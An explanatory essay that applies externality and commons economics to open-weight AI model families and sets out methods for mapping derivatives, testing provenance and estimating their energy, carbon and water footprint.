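# Externalities and commons problems in shared open-weight AI models

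## What is shared and what can be used up

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight AI model, which are the numbers its neural network learned in training. Whoever has the weights can copy, alter and run the model without asking its developer. Most people who do this have ordinary, useful purposes, but some of the costs fall on others who had no say, such as a household that shares a river with a data centre, or a person who receives a scam message from a copy without safeguards. Economists use the term "externality" for a cost or benefit that falls on people other than the one who makes the decision. A commons is a shared resource that is hard to keep people from using and that use can deplete.

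The ideas of externalities and commons problems are much older than AI, and they only partly fit open-weight models. The model itself does not get used up, so anyone assessing it has to work out which other resource does, who uses it up and who bears the loss.

People often call open-weight models "open source", but most releases leave out the training pipeline and the datasets, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. The term "open-weight" covers releases with or without them.

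### From release to a stranger's server

Suppose a developer trains a language model and uploads the weights to Hugging Face, a model hub (a site where people publish and download models). The uploaded model is a base model, which others use to make their own models, called derivatives. The base model and all its derivatives form a model family.

Hugging Face's *Model Cards* documentation lists four ways a derivative can relate to its base model. A legal-software company, for example, might fine-tune a model by training it further on contracts, which changes the weights. A student with less computing power might train an adapter, a small set of additional parameters that works only alongside the original ones. Someone else might quantize the company's version, storing each parameter with fewer bits so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. Hugging Face encourages uploaders to offer quantized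 versions for this reason. A fourth person might merge the legal model with another, combining their weights into a single new set, so that the result has two base models.

People can adapt large open-weight models without a laboratory. *Sustainable Open-Source AI Requires Tracking the Cumulative Footprint of Derivatives* (Raza, Zarubiieva and colleagues, 2026) reports that storing parameters in 8 bits can cut a model's memory needs to about a quarter, and that a method combining quantization with adapters can fine-tune a model of 65 billion parameters on a single 48-gigabyte graphics processor.

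A stranger then downloads the quantized legal model, puts it on a rented server and connects it to a website. This running copy, which answers requests, is a deployment. Its lineage, the chain of parents back to the base model, runs from the quantized version through the company's fine-tune to the original upload. The developer probably knows nothing about it. Tse and colleagues describe this lack of visibility as general. Once the weights are out, developers cannot monitor deployments or trace a case of misuse to its source, and a correction reaches a copy only if the person running it installs it. A company that serves a closed model from its own machines can correct it for everyone at once.

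Families can be very large. Constellation Research, quoting a Hugging Face report, gives 151,448 derivatives for Qwen, the model line of the Chinese company Alibaba, with roughly 180 to 210 new ones a day through the first seven months of 2026. The figure counts entries on one hub, so it leaves out private copies and doesn't measure how many derivatives people run. Families also cross borders. Hugging Face (2026) reported that most of the new models that trended on the hub in 2025 came from China or derived from Chinese models, so the developer, the person who altered the model and the person running it may well be subject to three different legal systems.

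### Why the weights do not wear out

Economists sort goods into four types by whether they are rival and whether they are excludable. A good is rival if one person's use leaves less for others, and excludable if someone can keep others from using it.

| | Easy to keep people out | Hard to keep people out |
|---|---|---|
| **Use leaves less for others** | Private good: food, an hour on a rented chip | Common-pool resource: a fishery, a river basin |
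| **Use leaves as much as before** | Toll good: a theatre, a closed model behind a paid interface | Public good: a weather forecast, released model weights |

The scheme in this form goes back to the political economists Elinor and Vincent Ostrom. *The Ostroms and the contestable nature of goods* (2022) explains that they treated both properties as matters of degree that depend on existing technology and institutions, so a good can move from one category to another. Before release, for example, model weights sit on the developer's servers and outsiders pay for access. Release makes the same file a public good by changing only who can get hold of it.

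Released weights are almost entirely non-rival, since downloading a copy leaves the original unchanged. Linåker and Runeson (2022) argue in *Sustaining Open Data as a Digital Common* that a digital resource even gains value as its community grows, because a larger community is more likely to sustain it. They conclude that managers of a digital commons should encourage use, whereas managers of a shared pasture have to limit it. The scarce resources, in their account, are the labour and computing power needed for maintenance.

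Anyone can get the file, but the chips that run it are private goods. Tse and colleagues note that serving or fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and skill. The price of hardware therefore excludes some people from using those models, but hardly anyone from using a small quantized one.

Some writers call the weights themselves a commons. In *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) accepts that copying does not diminish the weights but points out that people still have to curate, document and host them, and that this work is rival. The argument holds for upkeep, but it is apt to mislead an assessment of harm because it directs attention to the weights, which heavy use leaves intact, rather than to the resources around the model family that use can deplete.

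### What runs down instead

The atmosphere is the clearest case. Training and running models takes electricity, much electricity generation emits greenhouse gases, and the air can absorb only so much before the climate changes. Helbling (2010), in *What Are Externalities?*, an explainer for the International Monetary Fund, calls the atmosphere a global public good, while Elinor Ostrom counted it among the common-pool resources. Helbling has in mind breathing, which leaves plenty of air for everybody else, whereas Ostrom had in mind emissions, which take up room that others can no longer use. Emissions are the use that matters for the costs of computing, and for that use the atmosphere is rival.

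Fresh water belongs in the same category, but its scarcity is local. Many data centres cool their machines by evaporation, and Raza and colleagues distinguish between the water a facility takes from a source and the water it never returns. The unreturned water drives shortages, and the harm it does depends on the river basin, whereas a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it is emitted.

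Defenders' time also looks like a common-pool resource, but the evidence is thinner. People patch servers, answer abuse reports and take down phishing pages, and they can't spend the same hour on two careless deployments. Nobody can easily stop a stranger from creating such work. The closest support is an analogy rather than a measurement. Linåker and Runeson's point about labour concerns open data, and it has a parallel in open-source software that its maintainers abandon.

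Public trust is even harder to assess. A company that serves a closed model can add a watermark or other label to its output as it is generated. Someone who runs an open-weight model can leave the label out, or remove it from a model that has one built in. Tse and colleagues argue that this makes it substantially harder for platforms, fact-checkers and ordinary readers to tell synthetic material from authentic material. If each undetected fake makes people a little less ready to believe the next genuine photograph, forgers use up trust that honest speakers also need. This is plausible, but Tse and colleagues do not measure it, and closed models and human liars use up the same trust. An assessor can reasonably list trust as something at risk but should be wary of any attempt to quantify it.

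### Where private and social gain part

The economist Arthur Pigou set out the general problem a century ago. In Pigou, in *The Economics of Welfare*| terms

A person who serves a paying customer may incidentally help or harm others, and nobody can make those others pay for the help or get them compensation for the harm. The person therefore considers only some of the action's effects. The IPCC, the United Nations' climate panel, defines social cost as private cost plus external cost.

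An action brings the actor a private benefit b and a private cost c, and imposes an external cost e on others. The actor goes ahead if b is greater than c, but society gains only if b is greater than c + e. When b is between c and c + e, the actor goes ahead even though society loses.

Suppose 1,000 people each consider putting up a copy of the same model, with b = 10, c = 8 and e = 3. Each would gain 10 − 8 = 2, so they all go ahead. But each copy also causes other people a loss of 3, so its net value to society is 10 − 8 − 3 = −1. In total, the people who put up copies gain 2,000 and others lose 3,000, which leaves society 1,000 worse off even though nobody miscalculated or meant any harm.

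The numbers are invented, and it is easy to read too much into the model. An actor with b = 12 should still run a copy, because its benefit exceeds the full cost of 11. If cheaper technology lowers c from 8 to 4, actors with b = 10 now each produce a social gain of 3, but actors with b = 6, who would have stayed out before, now run copies and each cause a social loss of 1. Whether the total improves depends on how many actors of each kind there are.

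The external cost can also change from one copy to the next. The ecologist Garrett Hardin observed that a plainsman who killed a bison for its tongue did little harm when the herds were huge, but that the same act would appal people once only a few thousand animals remained. The relevant e is therefore the external cost of adding one more deployment to those already running.

In the example, the victims could offer each actor 2.50 to stop, which is more than the 2 the actor stands to gain and less than the 3 the victims stand to lose. Ronald Coase raised this possibility in 1960, and Helbling says it requires clear property rights, low transaction costs and no hidden information. Someone who loses money to a scam from an unknown server can't make such an offer because they don't know whom to pay.

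### Hardin's pasture and Ostrom's fishery

*The Tragedy of the Commons* (Hardin, 1968) describes a pasture open to all. A herdsman who adds an animal gets nearly all the proceeds, which Hardin writes as +1, but bears only a fraction of the damage from overgrazing, written as −1, because all the herdsmen share it. Every herdsman therefore adds animals, and Hardin concludes that "Freedom in a commons brings ruin to all".

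The same logic can apply to the thousand deployers if we assume that only they suffer the harm and that they share it equally. Each then bears 3/1,000 = 0.003 units of harm from their own copy. Since 10 is greater than 8.003, they all go ahead, but each also bears a share of the harm from everyone else's copies. Each ends up with 10 − 8 − 3 = −1, compared with zero if none had gone ahead.

Hardin added that pollution is the same problem in reverse, because people put something into the commons instead of taking something out. This half of the essay fits AI better than the pasture does, and Raza and colleagues in effect rely on it when they apply Hardin to derivatives and name the atmosphere and fresh water as the commons. Hardin also proposed a different remedy for pollution. Air and flowing water are harder to fence off as private property than a pasture is, so he called for laws or taxes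 that make polluting more expensive than cleaning up, which he summed up as "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon".

Elinor Ostrom's reply, *Reflections on the Commons* (1990), restates the pasture as a game for two herders. If both hold back, each earns 10. If both overgraze, each earns nothing. If only one overgrazes, that herder earns 11 and the other loses 1. Each herder earns more by overgrazing whatever the other does, so two herders who cannot make a binding agreement end up with nothing. Ostrom accepts this arithmetic but objects that real herders can often talk, make rules and watch one another. Policy that treats them as unable to change the game will overlook this.

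Ostrom's example is the inshore fishery at Alanya in Turkey, where about 100 local fishers had come to blows over the best spots. After more than a decade of trial and error, they settled on a system in which they list the licensed fishers and the usable sites each September and draw lots for starting places. Each boat moves one site east every day until January, then one site west every day after that, so that all get an equal chance at the migrating fish. Enforcement takes almost no effort, because whoever has a good spot that day turns up early and will notice an intruder. Ostrom reported failures of such arrangements as well as successes, and argued that neither the state nor the market is uniformly successful. From many such cases she drew a set of design principles for lasting self-government.

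Hardin's and Ostrom's views are closer than the usual telling suggests. Hardin narrowed his claim in a later encyclopedia entry, Econlib's *The Tragedy of the Commons*, which says that the "unmanaged commons" ends in ruin, and that even this can work while nothing is scarce. Garrido-Merchán likewise stresses that Hardin modelled open access, in which a resource has no rules, while Ostrom studied resources with rules made by their users. The state also played a part in Alanya, where national legislation gave the cooperative its standing and the fishers deposited their list with the mayor.

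Ostrom's reply seems to carry over only partly to open-weight models. The Alanya fishers were few, licensed and able to see one another, while people who deploy open-weight models are numerous and mostly unknown. The most important difference is that the fishers themselves suffered when the fishery did badly, whereas much of the harm from open-weight models lands on outsiders. In the version of the example where deployers bear all the harm, every one of them would do better under an agreement to stop, but where outsiders bear it, the deployers are 2,000 ahead and have no self-interested reason to agree. Self-made rules look more promising in smaller circles whose members deal with each other repeatedly, such as the companies that host models for others, than across a whole model family.

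### No way to take a release back

Tse and colleagues describe open-weight release as one-directional. A developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but cannot recall them afterward. Deleting the files from a hub stops new downloads there, but people who already have copies keep them and can upload them elsewhere.

A person who runs a server can switch it off and stop its emissions and spam, but once the weights are released, nobody can undo the general ability to start another server. The developer therefore has to decide whether to release them while knowing little about who will use them or how large e will be, and cannot reverse the release when better information comes in. This is a stronger argument for testing before release than for waiting indefinitely, since a delay also postpones any good the release would do, including for people who would never appear in the developer's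 accounts.

### Benefits that spill over

Externalities can be positive. Helbling's standard example is research, which adds to knowledge that other people use without paying. Private firms therefore do less of it than would be best for everyone. Tse and colleagues' framework sorts the benefits of open weights into four groups: transparency and oversight, AI research, adoption and innovation, and a wider spread of power. It also cites the *International AI Safety Report 2026* for the view that these benefits may outweigh the added risk. Z.AI, one of the two organisations behind the framework, develops open models and so has an interest in the answer, though the framework also describes the risks plainly.

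Not all of these benefits are external. A firm that saves money by building on free weights, or keeps its data on its own premises, gains a private benefit, which is already included in b. An outside researcher who finds and publishes a flaw in a base model provides an external benefit to everyone who runs a derivative. Whether a benefit is external also depends on whose decision is being assessed. For a developer who releases the weights without charge, nearly all the gains to users and nearly all the harm they do are external. An assessor who adds up benefits for both the developer's and the users' decisions has to count each gain only once.

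With an external benefit s, society gains if b + s is greater than c + e. If each copy in the example of the thousand deployers also brings other people a benefit of 2, the two sides become 12 and 11, and the loss of 1,000 becomes a gain of 1,000. People may also fail to do something that would benefit society. Someone with b = 7 and c = 8 will not publish a careful safety test, even if it would be worth 4 to others and harm no one, and society forgoes a gain of 3.

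## Mapping a model family

Whether the copies of an open-weight model do society more harm than good depends partly on how many there are and what they have in common, so an assessor needs a map of the model family before adding up harms and benefits. If a researcher finds a flaw in a base model, for instance, the map should show which derivatives probably inherited it, who published them and how often people download them. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that one person anywhere in a long chain of modifications can introduce harmful behaviour, so the map has to include the intermediate steps as well as the base model.

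The assessor first collects the parent models that uploaders have declared, joins them into a graph and weights the graph by downloads. This is slow but simple. The assessor then tests models whose parent is missing or doubtful, which is harder and requires the models' weights or at least their outputs.

### Collecting declared parents

Each model on Hugging Face has a metadata record that lists details such as its licence, languages and task. An uploader can add a "base_model" tag that names the parent model and the kind of derivation. In the earlier example of the legal model, the tag on the quantized version would name the company's fine-tune, and the tag on the fine-tune would name the original upload.

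In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) collected these records for all 1.86 million models then public on the hub. The hub's interface returns at most 1,000 models per list, so they paged through one list after another and then requested the model cards, which are the documentation pages, one by one. Without the cards, the dataset is about 500 megabytes, so this step is easy to repeat.

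The gaps are large, though. The dataset has 191,072 declared fine-tuning links, or about one for every ten models. The models without any link include base models, experiments that nobody built on, and derivatives whose uploader left the tag out, and the metadata gives no way to tell these apart. About a third of all models had no card, and missing cards were far more common among models without declared relatives. Further down a lineage the cards also get thinner. A child's card was on average about half as long as its parent's, and around 30% of derivatives' cards contained wording that marks text as automatically generated. (Licences change along the way too, often to looser terms.)

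Laufer and colleagues compared metadata across model families and found that two fine-tunes of the same parent resemble each other more than either resembles the parent, because fine-tunes tend to depart from their parents in similar ways. An assessor who fills in a missing parent by choosing the model with the most similar record will therefore often choose another fine-tune of the same parent.

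Human readers are better at identifying a model's parents. For *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) paid trained annotators to look up the parents of 2,875 heavily downloaded models. The annotators checked the accompanying paper or code repository when the model card didn't name a parent. They counted a model as derived from another only if it reused the other's weights, not just its architecture or code, and that rule is worth copying. Nobody can do this by hand for millions of models, so it makes sense to reserve it for those with the most downloads or many descendants.

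### Drawing the graph

In the graph, each model is a point and each derivation is an arrow from parent to child. If nobody merges models, every derivative has one parent and the family forms a tree.

Laufer and colleagues use IBM's language model Granite 3.1 as an example. Its family tree spans five generations and contains the base model and 146 derivatives. The base model has 18 children, of which 5 are fine-tunes and 13 are quantized versions. Only two of these children, both fine-tunes, have children of their own. The other 128 derivatives all descend from one of these two, which a plain list of derivatives would not show. If one of the two has a flaw of its own, or its parent is listed incorrectly, the error affects a whole branch.

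Most families seem to be wide rather than deep. The dataset has 191,072 fine-tuning links but only 40,922 chains from a grandparent to a grandchild. Some lineages, however, run to nearly 40 generations.

Merged models are harder to map because they belong to two families at once. Laufer and colleagues left merges out of their comparison of relatives and used only the first-listed parent when measuring depth. They warn that if merging becomes popular, nearly all models on the hub could end up connected in one graph. An assessor who wants to trace flaws should record both parents, since either could be the source.

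Developers often publish a model in several sizes, and whether these belong to one family is also a matter of convention. Laufer and colleagues treat a size as a separate family if it is listed as its own base model, so Qwen1.5 with 0.5 billion parameters and Qwen1.5 with 1.8 billion belong to different families. This fits the definition of a derivative when the developer trained each size separately. But it can hide a weakness that both sizes got from the same training data, so the assessor should at least note which base models come from the same developer and release.

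### How large the largest families are

Published counts usually group derivatives by brand. Hugging Face's August 2026 report counts 82,506 derivatives of Google's models, compared with the 151,448 already mentioned for Qwen. According to Constellation Research's quotation of the report, Qwen has 2.6 times as many derivatives as all of Meta's models and 4.7 times as many as Meta's Llama models alone, which implies about 58,000 for Meta and 32,000 for Llama. According to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026), a Chinese news article about Hugging Face's newer report of November 30, 2026, Qwen has now passed 170,000 derivatives, roughly what the earlier pace of about 200 a day would produce.

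Alibaba told Fortune (2026) that it has released more than 460 open models, and that these have led to over 300,000 derivatives. The Next Web's *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model* compares this with the hub's count, which is about half as large. Both figures could be right if Alibaba includes derivatives on other sites, but outsiders can check only what is on a public hub, so an assessment should use the hub's count.

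The bigger problem with brand totals is that they combine many model families. Hugging Face's undated table *hf derivatives monthly* lists 134,553 derivatives for Qwen across 271 base models, or about 500 each. Black Forest Labs, which makes image generators, had 38,823 derivatives across 17 base models, or almost 2,300 each. Its total is far smaller than Qwen's, but a flaw in one of its base models would on average reach more than four times as many derivatives as a flaw in one of Qwen's.

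The same table also breaks derivatives down by type. About 70% of Qwen's were adapters, 21% were fine-tunes and 7% were quantized versions. For the models listed under "meta", fine-tunes outnumbered adapters by 21,056 to 13,225. The merges column is zero for every organisation, although the hub certainly has merged models, so anyone studying merges needs another source.

Totals accumulate over years, so they are a poor measure of what people build on now. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) instead tracks new derivatives by month. It covers about 1,500 mainstream language models, counts only derivatives with more than five lifetime downloads, and excludes copies merely repackaged to run on a personal computer. By this measure, Qwen's share of new derivatives rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026, while Meta's fell from a peak of 44% to 11%. Lambert and Brand attribute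 an odd spike in June 2024 mostly to spam that got past the filter.

### Weighting by downloads

Most derivatives are downloaded so rarely that they can't do much harm or good. 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, a Chinese article on the August report, says that across the whole hub, about 85.6% of models had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, and 1.5% of repositories accounted for 99.2% of downloads.

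Longpre and colleagues conducted the most careful study of downloads, with access to Hugging Face's internal weekly records from June 2020 to August 2025. They counted at most one download per user per day so that programs fetching the same file every few minutes would not distort the figures. They also dropped models with fewer than 200 total downloads, which left 851,000 of 1.88 million models but kept 97.6% of all downloads.

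Losing 2.4% of downloads matters little for a study of market power. It is a greater concern when assessing harm, because a derivative tuned to write scam messages can do plenty of damage with 150 downloads. The dataset also covers only models that were still public when the researchers collected it, so it omits the download histories of models that had already been deleted, even though copies and derivatives of them can remain elsewhere.

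The two sets of figures are hard to reconcile. The August report covers 2.96 million models. If 14.4% of them have 200 downloads or more, that is about 426,000 models, half the number Longpre and colleagues found a year earlier. Deletions can hardly explain so large a drop. Downloads were probably counted differently in the two reports, which is a good reason not to combine numbers from different reports in one calculation.

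The assessor must also decide whom to credit with downloads. If people download the quantized legal model 1,000 times, the assessor can assign those downloads to the person who quantized it, or follow the lineage back and assign them to the developer of the base model. Longpre and colleagues use both methods for different purposes. The assessor should follow the lineage to find out how far a flaw in the base model may have spread, but look at the account users download from to find out who can get them a corrected file.

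People often download a model from an intermediary's account rather than the developer's. Longpre and colleagues describe intermediaries who quantize other people's models, convert them to other file formats or adapt them. Three such groups, lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community, together received over 22% of downloads in the most recent year of the study. When a developer corrects a base model, people who use these repackaged copies get the correction only if the intermediary repackages it too. These few accounts can also pass a warning on to many users, which makes them a promising place to start.

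Intermediaries also distort family counts. In the August report, the third-largest source of derivatives after Qwen and Google was Unsloth, a community account that publishes quantized versions and builds prepared for fine-tuning. Many of its builds are versions of Qwen. If a count goes back only one step, models derived from those builds are counted under Unsloth, so Qwen's family is larger than the number of models listed with Qwen as their parent. Lambert and Brand leave out repackaged copies, which makes sense for measuring new work, but an assessor tracing a flaw needs to include them.

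In the hand-annotated sample, Longpre and colleagues found that 21% of downloads went to models made by supervised fine-tuning (training on examples of the desired answers), 16% to models whose makers had continued the original training on more data, and 4% to quantized versions. Models two or more derivations deep received 7%. Since most downloads in this sample were of a base model or a model one step away from it, an assessor who checks the base and its most popular direct derivatives will cover most downloads.

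The 7% comes from a sample of the 200 most downloaded models of each week, which account for about half of all downloads. Obscure models may well have longer lineages. The sample also goes back to 2020, when hardly anyone quantized models. Quantized models' share of downloads rose from 3.8% in 2024 to 12.2% in 2025, and people often quantize a model that someone else has already fine-tuned, so the present share of deep derivatives is probably higher than 7%.

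### Why downloads are not use

Hugging Face counts a request for a model's files as a download whether a person or a program makes it, so download counts can overstate use. Longpre and colleagues cite OPT-125M, a language model that Meta released in 2022, as a case of automatic downloads with "minimal actual usage". Newer models long ago surpassed it, but vLLM, a popular program for serving language models, uses it in automated software tests because it is small. When a developer proposes a change to vLLM, a test machine fetches a model, checks that the changed program can load and run it, and then typically discards the copy. Each fetch can add to the download count, though no one reads the model's answers and it isn't left running after the test.

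Their remedy is to count a download only if it happens within a year of the model's creation. They reason that better models are usually available by then and that automated requests gradually come to make up most of the downloads. This excludes the recent downloads of OPT-125M, but also those by every hospital or shop that still relies on a model from two years ago. Those are the deployments most likely to have missed corrections, so an assessor looking for neglected copies would do better to keep old models in the count and investigate the suspicious ones individually.

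The effect extends beyond one model. According to a secondhand summary of the August report (news.baeke.info, 2026), 13 of the 25 most downloaded models date from 2022 and none from 2026. One small model that turns sentences into numbers for search engines had 1.55 billion downloads in seven months. Search systems rely on such models, so some of this must be real use, but the count does not measure how much.

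Downloads can also understate use. Lambert and Brand note that a company may download a model once, keep it on its own machines and serve it to any number of customers, and that cloud services store copies in the same way. A test machine that fetches a model 500 times therefore adds 500 times as many downloads to the count as a company that fetches it once for a million customers. One hub's count also leaves out downloads from other hubs, such as ModelScope.

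One alternative is to count the text that models process. Lambert and Brand use figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests on to many different models. In January 2026 DeepSeek and Xiaomi led there with 31.1% and 27.2% of the text handled by open models. Meta's share had fallen from 37.4% a year earlier to zero, even though about a tenth of new derivatives still came from Llama. Lambert and Brand find that the various measures are strongly correlated overall. Longpre and colleagues considered OpenRouter but decided against it because it covers a limited range of models and users and favours models that are not available through other such services. The disagreement between measures matters little for broad trends but can be decisive for a single family, since someone who relied on OpenRouter alone would conclude that nobody uses Llama.

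Small models also dominate downloads. According to 华尔街见闻, models with under a billion parameters account for 83% of historical downloads among models of known size, and those with over 100 billion account for 1%. A large model needs much more computing power per answer, so a map weighted by downloads is a poor guide to resource use. An assessor can use the map to help decide which derivatives to examine first, but needs other evidence, such as internet scans for responding servers, to count deployments.

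### Testing a doubtful parent

The assessor's weighted graph now has some popular models that aren't connected to any family and some whose declared parent looks wrong. A provenance test can help by inferring from weights or outputs whether one model descends from another.

If the weights are available, the assessor can compare them directly. Two models of the same design have weights arranged in the same way, so the assessor can subtract each weight in one from its counterpart in the other and measure the overall size of the differences. Training starts from random numbers, so two models trained separately should end up with different weights, while fine-tuning usually changes the weights only a little. If two models are much closer than separate training would leave them, they almost certainly have a common origin.

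This works only for complete models in a comparable form, so the assessor must first combine an adapter with its suspected base model. The uploader has a good reason to name the base, because nobody could use the adapter without knowing it.

When the suspect model is running on somebody else's server, the assessor may have nothing but its answers. The usual approach is a statistical test:

1. Send the same 1,000 short prompts to the suspect, to the suspected ancestor and to several unrelated models, and record the next word each one produces.
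2. Count how often the suspect agrees with each of the others.
3. Check whether its agreement with the suspected ancestor is higher than its agreement with the unrelated models by more than chance would allow.

Suppose the suspect model agrees with its possible ancestor on 620 prompts and with the closest unrelated model on 480. If the true rates were equal, a gap of 140 would be about six times the typical random variation, so chance is an implausible explanation. The comparison with unrelated models is needed because all competent language models agree on easy words. An assessor testing many possible ancestors also needs a stricter threshold, because a 1% risk of a false match per test would produce one false match on average across 100 unrelated candidates.

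Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Witness Overlap*, ran an output-based test that Nikolic, Baluta and Saxena published in 2025. They applied it to 176 language models from 16 families, with one base model per family and 160 descendants in all. The test missed 14 of the 160 true pairs of base and descendant, and wrongly matched 1 of 2,400 unrelated pairs.

These results are good, but how far a match can be trusted depends on how rare true descendants are. Suppose an assessor screens a million models without declared parents against one base model, and 10,000 of them descend from it. At the same error rates, the test would find about 9,100 of them and produce about 410 false matches, so a match would nearly always be right. If only 100 descend from it, the test would find about 90 and still produce over 400 false matches, so most matches would be wrong. The false-match rate is also estimated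 from a single error, so the true rate could easily be several times higher or lower. A match from a broad sweep should therefore lead to a closer look before any accusation.

A developer can also mark a base model before release so that models derived from it can be identified later. To add one kind of mark, a fingerprint, the developer trains the base model to respond to a secret nonsense string with an unrelated word, then later checks whether a suspect model gives the same response. If an unrelated model had a 1 in 1,000 chance of matching each fingerprint, it would match three or more out of ten about once in eight million tests. Another kind, a weight watermark, is a faint pattern in the weights that only someone with the right key can detect. Checking for a watermark requires the suspect model's weights, whereas checking for a fingerprint requires only its responses.

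Nobody can add a mark to copies that are already in circulation, so marks don't help map existing families. Fine-tuning or merging may weaken a mark, and someone who wants to hide a model's origin can try to remove it, so a missing mark is only weak evidence that a model is unrelated. Publishing the secret questions lets anyone check a model but also lets anyone train the answers away, while keeping them secret means outsiders have to take the developer's word for the result. The risk of a false match can be calculated in advance, but measuring how well a mark survives requires fine-tuning, quantizing and merging marked models and testing the results. An assessor should ask for those figures before relying on a mark.

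### Telling parent from child

An assessor who learns that two models are related can't tell from that alone which came first. The size of the difference between two models is the same in either direction, and so is the rate at which their answers agree. Li and colleagues point out that most existing provenance tests rely on such symmetric evidence, so they can detect kinship but not which model descends from the other. If the assessor draws the arrow in the graph the wrong way round, the search for a flaw's origin will lead to the wrong publisher.

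Upload dates only sometimes help identify which model is the parent. Someone may release a parent after its child, or delete the parent and upload it again. The hub also shows March 2, 2022 as the upload date for every model uploaded before then.

Li and colleagues break the symmetry by adding a third model from the same family, which they call a witness. On a flat map, the parent might sit at (0, 0), one child at (1, 0) and the witness, another child, at (0, 1). The two children are 90 degrees apart as seen from the parent, but the parent and the witness are only 45 degrees apart as seen from the first child, because the way to either leads back toward the parent. Real models have millions or billions of dimensions, and in so many dimensions the changes made by separate fine-tunes are usually nearly perpendicular. The assessor measures the angle between the witness and the other model from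 each of the two models being compared, and takes the one with the wider angle to be the parent.

Li and colleagues also work out when this fails. Call the cosine of the angle at the parent ρ, so that 0 means a right angle and 1 means the same direction. Let λ be the size of the child's change divided by the size of the witness's change. The cosine at the child is then

(λ − ρ) / √(λ² + 1 − 2λρ)

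The method requires the cosine at the child to be larger than ρ, the cosine at the parent, which is true exactly when ρ is less than λ/2. In the map above, λ = 1 and ρ = 0, so the cosines are 0.71 at the child and 0 at the parent, and the method identifies the parent correctly. But if the child has changed only a tenth as much as the witness (λ = 0.1) and the two changes are slightly aligned (ρ = 0.1), the cosine is 0 at the child and 0.1 at the parent, and the method mistakes the child for the parent. The method is therefore less reliable for lightly fine-tuned models and for siblings trained on similar material.

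On the 16 families, the method identified the right direction in 95.3% of 1,542 trials using a single witness. Two earlier methods that use no witness were right in 76.9% and 74.4% of trials, where guessing would give 50%. Almost half of the 73 errors came from one family, the very small SmolLM2-135M. Averaging over all available witnesses raised accuracy to 99.4%. Rounding has little effect on accuracy, and the method was right in 794 of 800 trials when the researchers reduced only the child to 8 bits.

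Distinguishing a parent and child from two siblings is harder still. To find the direction of descent, the assessor only has to see which of two angles is wider. With siblings, both angles are fairly narrow, because from either model the other sibling and the witness both lie roughly toward the common parent. The assessor then has to decide how narrow is too narrow for a parent, and the right cut-off differs between families. With a cut-off set on other families, Li and colleagues reached 82.4% accuracy, averaged over the two kinds of pair so that guessing would again give 50%. Roughly one pair in six is therefore misclassified, which is too many for settling a dispute over who copied whom.

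These results come from fairly clean data. Nearly all the models were direct children of a base model, and the correct answers came from the hub's own metadata, so the results don't show how well the method works on models whose uploaders declared the wrong parent. The method needs at least one other family member, and it doesn't identify which models went into a merge. Li and colleagues have not tested it against people who tamper with weights to hide a model's origin, who have the most to gain from a wrong answer. An assessor can allow for these limits by recording the evidence for each arrow in the graph, whether an uploader's tag, an annotator's reading or a test with its error rate, so that others can see which links depend on someone's claim rather than a test.

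## Adding up energy, carbon and water

With a map of the model family in hand, an assessor can estimate what the derivatives cost in electricity, carbon emissions and water. Raza and colleagues use three formulas from earlier work on the footprint of training:

- electricity (kWh) = GPU-hours × average power (watts) × PUE ÷ 1,000
- carbon (kg of CO2) = electricity × carbon intensity of the grid
- water (litres) = electricity × WUE

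A GPU-hour is one graphics processor working for one hour. PUE, or power usage effectiveness, is a data centre's total electricity use divided by the part that reaches the computers, so a PUE of 1.1 means cooling and other overheads add 10%. Carbon intensity is measured in kilograms emitted per kilowatt-hour. WUE, or water usage effectiveness, is measured in litres consumed per kilowatt-hour, and Raza and colleagues include the water that power stations consume. They give typical ranges of 1.1 to 1.2 for the PUE of very large data centres, 0.1 to 0.6 for carbon intensity and 1.8 to 4.0 for WUE.

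In their worked example, somebody fine-tunes the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 for four hours on a single A100, a data-centre GPU. The method is QLoRA, the combination of quantization and adapters described earlier. The run uses 4 × 400 × 1.1 ÷ 1,000 = 1.76 kWh of electricity. At 0.4 kg of CO2 per kilowatt-hour, it emits 0.70 kg, and it consumes 3.2 to 7.0 litres of water.

The example labels the energy as "measured", but the 400 watts are the chip's rated maximum. Raza and colleagues say elsewhere that real draw is usually 60–80% of the maximum, which would give 1.06 to 1.41 kWh. The uncertainties multiply for large training runs. Their estimates for GPT-4 range from 1,584 to 12,816 tonnes of CO2 depending on the assumed power draw, overhead and grid, with the grid contributing most of the uncertainty.

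The choice of accounting rule can matter even more. Meta's *Llama 3.1 8B* model card reports that training all three Llama 3.1 models emitted 11,390 tonnes by the location-based method, which uses the emissions of the local grid. The figure is zero by the market-based method, which credits the company for the renewable electricity it buys. An assessor who compares a base model with its derivatives should use location-based figures for both, since the formulas above don't account for purchases of renewable electricity.

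Raza and colleagues report that a mid-sized data centre can use about 1.1 million litres of water a day, roughly as much as 1,000 households, and that Google's site in Council Bluffs, Iowa, consumed about 4.9 billion litres of drinking water in 2024. Water shortages are local, so a model family's total water use is of little help in assessing them unless the assessor also knows where the machines are. Even then, some of the water counted in the WUE figure may have been used by a power station in another basin.

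### Llama 3's derivatives against its training

Raza and colleagues argue that the derivatives of an open model can together use more resources than the base model did. For Llama 3, they assume 146 derivatives at 1 to 500 GPU-hours each and estimate the total at 0.5 to 3 times the 7.7 million GPU-hours of the original training.

The figures are inconsistent. Even if all 146 derivatives took the full 500 GPU-hours, they would use 73,000 in total, under 1% of the GPU-hours used in training. Reaching 0.5 times the training figure would take 7,700 derivatives at 500 GPU-hours each, and reaching 3 times would take 46,200. With only 146 derivatives, each would have to use between 26,000 and 158,000 GPU-hours to reach that range.

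The number 146 also comes from another family, the Granite 3.1 tree that Laufer and colleagues mapped. Llama's family is far larger, so the claim could still be true with the right count.

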